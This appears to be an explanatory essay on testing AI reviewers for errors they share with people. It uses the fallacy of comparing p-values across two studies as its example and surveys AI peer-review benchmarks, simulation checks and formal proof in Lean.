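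The case is evidence that models can get past the beliefs in their training text. It is weaker evidence about auditing, because mathematicians knew that the grid was only a conjecture, and the model was solving a problem rather than checking someone's method. The experts had also expected the opposite result, but they could accept this one because they could check each step of the proof. Researchers who disagree about whether a common experimental design is sound usually have nothing as decisive to check.

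## How can an auditor be tested for errors it shares, and what helps?

For some common research mistakes, a short calculation shows that the method is wrong, whatever the field thinks of it. These mistakes are the best material for testing whether an auditor shares people's blind spots, because the answer key doesn't depend on those people's judgment.

### Two studies that only seem to disagree

Suppose two teams study the same drug. One estimates that it lowers a symptom score by 25 points (p = 0.012), and the other estimates 10 points (p = 0.32). Both estimates have a standard error of 10, which is roughly how far chance alone typically moves an estimate from the truth. The estimates differ by 15 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 14, so chance could easily explain it. Someone who compares only the p-values might still conclude that the drug worked in one study but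 not in the other, and then look for a reason, such as the patients' ages.

But the estimates differ by only 15 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. Two studies of the same effect would differ by at least this much about 29% of the time. The estimates come from a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. Gelman and Hal Stern gave the same warning in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). Their point goes beyond the arbitrariness of the 0.05 threshold, since even p-values as far apart as 0.012 and 0.32 can come from estimates that don't differ significantly.

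How often the rule "one is significant and the other isn't, so they differ" goes wrong depends on the studies' *power*, the chance that a study of a real effect reaches significance. If two studies of the same effect both have power P, then:

chance that exactly one is significant = P × (1 − P) + (1 − P) × P = 2P(1 − P)

With power of 50%, both studies succeed a quarter of the time, both fail a quarter of the time, and only one succeeds in the remaining half, which the rule falsely counts as conflicts. With power of 75%, the false conflict rate is still 37.5%, and it drops to 5% only when power reaches about 97%.

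Anyone who distrusts the algebra can run a short simulation:

1. Set the true effect in both studies to 1.96 standard errors, which gives each a 50% chance of significance.
2. Draw each study's estimate at random from a bell curve centred on the true effect.
3. Record whether exactly one estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors. This is the faulty rule.
4. Record whether the estimates differ by more than 1.96 × √2, or about 2.77, standard errors. This is the correct test.
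5. Repeat 10,000 times.

The faulty rule will report a conflict in about 5,000 pairs, and the correct test will report one in about 500. In *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, Bland and Altman (2011) simulated a version of this problem with two groups of patients whose treatments were equally good. They first compared each group with its own starting point. With power of 50%, exactly one group changed significantly in 5,026 of 10,000 trials. When they compared the groups directly, the difference was significant in 490.

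They also describe a real trial of an "anti-ageing" cream. Wrinkles improved significantly with the cream (p = 0.013) but not with the placebo (p = 0.11). The researchers presented this as evidence that the cream worked, but the difference between the groups wasn't significant.

The error is still very common. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 papers from 2019 to 2023 whose titles claimed that an effect depended on sex. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested males and females separately and treated a difference in significance as a difference between the sexes. Only 48 of the 200 supported the claim properly. The study found no link between the error and a journal's rank, so reviewers at prestigious journals evidently let it through too. The error is probably common in models' training text as a result.

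### Building the test

Testing an auditor for shared errors would require dozens of cases like this one. Examples include averaging the rates of groups of different sizes, treating a scan's detection rate as the probability of disease, and choosing a program's settings on its test set. People make all of these mistakes, and a calculation can show that each one is wrong.

The test would also need to disguise the error, because a model may recognise the phrase "significant in one group but not the other" without understanding what is wrong. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* describes a disguise that occurs naturally. Biologists often want to know which genes respond to an infection in one group of patients but not another. Some test each group separately and treat any gene that is significant in only one as specific to that group. With a threshold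 of 0.01, a gene with p-values of 0.009 and 0.011 would count as specific. A Venn diagram of the two gene lists hides the p-values and makes the groups look quite different.

Every flawed item should be paired with a sound version that has the same setting and conclusion. In the drug example, the sound version could change the first estimate from 25 to 60 and report the direct test of the difference between the estimates. That difference would be 50 points, about 3.5 standard errors, so the studies do conflict. An auditor that objects whenever a significant result appears beside a nonsignificant one will wrongly reject the sound version.

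People and models should then get the same items under the same conditions, with two questions about each:

- **Open:** What, if anything, is wrong with this analysis?
- **Named:** Does the analysis compare the two effects directly, and does its conclusion require that?

The open question has to come before the one that names the flaw, because the second reveals the flaw. An auditor that misses the flaw at first but recognises it when asked has learned the rule and didn't apply it. If it still defends the analysis, it either hasn't learned the rule or has learned the faulty one. Asking both questions also helps to distinguish shared errors from flaws that are just hard to spot. People and models may both overlook a flaw deep in a long methods section, but most of them should accept it once someone points it out.

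The next step is to count the flaws that both people and the model miss. In the earlier example with 100 flaws, they would share about 12 misses by chance and 24 if their misses were related. Chance will rarely move the number by more than five, so a test of that size could tell the two cases apart. Ten flaws would be too few, because if people missed four and the model missed three, they would share two or more misses about a third of the time by chance.

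The sound twins show how often the auditor raises false alarms, which matters most when flaws are rare. Suppose one paper in ten has a certain flaw, and an auditor catches 70% of the flawed papers but also flags 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 papers, it will correctly flag 70 and wrongly flag 180. Most of the flagged papers are therefore sound, and an editor who assumes that a flagged paper is probably flawed is neglecting the base rate.

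### Twelve AI reviewers and 357 errors

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that measures false alarms as well as misses, though it doesn't test human reviewers. It uses 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 on machine learning, with three altered copies of each. Each altered copy usually has four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the rest of the paper. The 357 errors range from subtle to blatant. Eleven reviewing systems read the altered copies and a clean copy of every paper, and a twelfth did the same for the astrophysics papers only. A panel of three models decided which errors each review had found.

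The table shows the percentage of errors that some of the systems found. The short prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the detailed prompt was nearly 6,000 words long.

| System | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
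| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 73.3 |

With the short prompt, the best and worst of the three plain models were 48.6 percentage points apart on astrophysics and 52.8 points apart on machine learning. A journal that says only that it uses "AI review" therefore tells readers very little about how well it checks for errors. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews of machine-learning papers, found less than 2% of the errors in either field. Its size may explain much of this, but learning to write like a reviewer clearly wasn't enough to make it good at finding errors.

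The team also tested its own system, Skepthical, which has four parts. The first downloads cited papers and checks the paper's claims against them. The second turns equations into code for a computer algebra program, and the third recalculates numbers in Python. The fourth uses several models to read the paper for general problems. Skepthical found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics, the most of the twelve systems. In machine learning it found 76.7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.5's 81.1%.

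Retrieving sources made the clearest difference. Skepthical, which downloaded the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and none of the other eleven systems found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers but never did. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature already, retrieval gave no advantage.

Access to code execution helped when the model used it. With the detailed prompt, Claude Code wrote 21 Python scripts of more than one line while reviewing the astrophysics papers and found 91.1% of the numerical errors, compared with 79.1% for the same model without tools. With the short prompt, Claude Code wrote no such scripts and found 42.2%.

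The algebra program contributed less than one might expect. Skepthical found 31 mathematical errors in astrophysics, but its mathematics part identified only seven of them, and models reading the whole paper found most of the others. A much simpler approach, GPT-5.5 with a 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error, found 68.9% of all errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning. Neither figure differed significantly from Skepthical's total.

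Telling a model what to look for can make it find errors that aren't there. The shorter list of errors had this drawback, which earlier experiments with hints about the type of flaw couldn't measure. On clean astrophysics papers, 17% to 27% of the plain models' flags were false alarms, compared with 1% to 9% for the one-sentence prompt and 3% to 6% for the detailed one.

Apart from two small open models, most systems had false alarm rates below 10%, and Skepthical's were 2.8% and 4.0%. Skepthical's figures deserve some caution because the team used its own mathematics part to decide whether flags about mathematics were false. If that part misread an equation while reviewing a paper, it could make the same mistake when judging the flag. Three models judged the flags about general issues, and they often disagreed.

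The benchmark also provides little evidence about errors of method. Most of the planted errors contradict something else in the paper, a cited source or a standard formula. The team deliberately excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments because these rarely have a clear right answer. A paper could declare the two drug studies in conflict and still have correct numbers, correct citations and no contradictions.

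### What calculation and proof can reach

Recalculating a paper's numbers catches slips, including those made by people explaining an error of method. In a blog post with the same title as Gelman and Stern's paper, a student compares an estimate of 27 (standard error 12.5) with one of 2.7 (standard error 1.2) and calls the difference significant. The difference is 24.3 with a standard error of about 12.6, which gives a p-value of 0.053, so it isn't significant by the usual standard. A few lines of code would catch this, but in the drug example they would confirm both p-values and miss the faulty comparison.

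An auditor can test a paper's comparison by simulating data in which the truth is known, applying the paper's whole method to it, and counting how often the method gives a false conclusion. If the paper claims that two groups differ, the obvious choice is to simulate groups that don't. Simulation has a big advantage over a checklist because the auditor doesn't need to know what kind of flaw to look for.

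But the simulation has to resemble the real study. If the real patients came from a few families and the simulated ones are unrelated, a method that wrongly treats relatives as independent will pass. The auditor must also simulate everything the researchers did. If they ran five tests and reported one, simulating only the reported test will make their method look fine.

The choice of answer key in a simulation also matters. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes building statistical problems with a program that generates data, runs the standard method for that type of data, and records the p-value and whether it falls below 0.05. The answer key is the standard method's result, not the effect that the program built into the data. This is a sensible way to teach a model to choose and run the usual test. But when that test misses a real effect, the model gets credit for missing it too, and the key couldn't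 reveal a fault in the test itself.

Checking that code runs without crashing is an even weaker test. In *CausalVerify* (2026), language models wrote analyses to estimate causal effects. Of the analyses that ran, 15.5% failed to recover the estimate that the benchmark had fixed in advance.

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step. Only the kernel has to be trustworthy, as Subramanian (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Lean*, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, the Lean proof was about 17 million lines long, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. No person could read it all, but Lean's developers confirmed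 it within about a day.

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but someone still has to check that this is the statement people wanted. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that the reviewers of Alpöge's proof did this separately. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a related mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen's team found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the paper published with it. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, but readers who trusted the paper because of that proof were relying on an argument Lean had never checked.

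Lean could prove that 2P(1 − P) equals one half when P is one half, but it couldn't establish that the two drug studies measured the same effect, that their patients were comparable, or that the symptom score reflects how ill people feel. If the teams chose a poor score, every number, simulation and proof could be correct and the studies would still answer the wrong question.

### Checking the checks

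A more general objection is that people devised the methods used to check human reasoning, including probability theory, the 5% threshold, the random number generator and Lean's rules of logic. If human methods are suspect, so are these checks and any checks on them.

A check that relies on human assumptions, as all checks do, can still be useful if it fails in different cases from the method it checks. Similarly, a second reviewer helps only by catching some of what the first one misses. Some checks, however, inherit the faults they are meant to find. For example, *Fisher-R1*'s answer key would repeat a fault in the standard method.

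Lean's users rely on this reasoning. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times reports that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. That is plausible for such a small program, but the coding agents that all drew the wrong circle show that it isn't guaranteed.

Tests of AI reviewers suggest that combining different systems catches more errors than rerunning one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important information. The best of 11 system configurations caught 71. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but pooling all the systems' findings raised the total to 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which pooling presumably also increases.

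The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Five of the systems came from five different companies. If their misses had been unrelated, all five would have missed only about two of the same errors, so different companies' systems do share some weaknesses. Failing to notice omissions is serious because researchers who report only their best result leave the same kind of gap.

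Checks that work in different ways seem less likely to miss the same errors. Skepthical missed 20% of numerical errors in astrophysics, and Claude Code with the detailed prompt missed 9%. Zubeldia and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.04 between the errors the two systems caught. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 2% of the errors. Both systems use Claude Opus 4.7, but Skepthical runs fixed checks on numbers that two models picked out, while Claude Code writes its own scripts.

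The algebra, the simulation and the direct comparison of the estimates are quite different checks, and the two-study rule fails all of them. To keep the rule, a researcher would have to deny that two independent events, each with a 50% chance of happening, come out differently half the time. People accept both the rule and this arithmetic, but they have much better reason to accept the arithmetic.

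Calculations of this kind cannot show whether a symptom score is worth measuring. The most useful check may be to ask someone outside the field, such as a patient, who never learned to take the score for granted.
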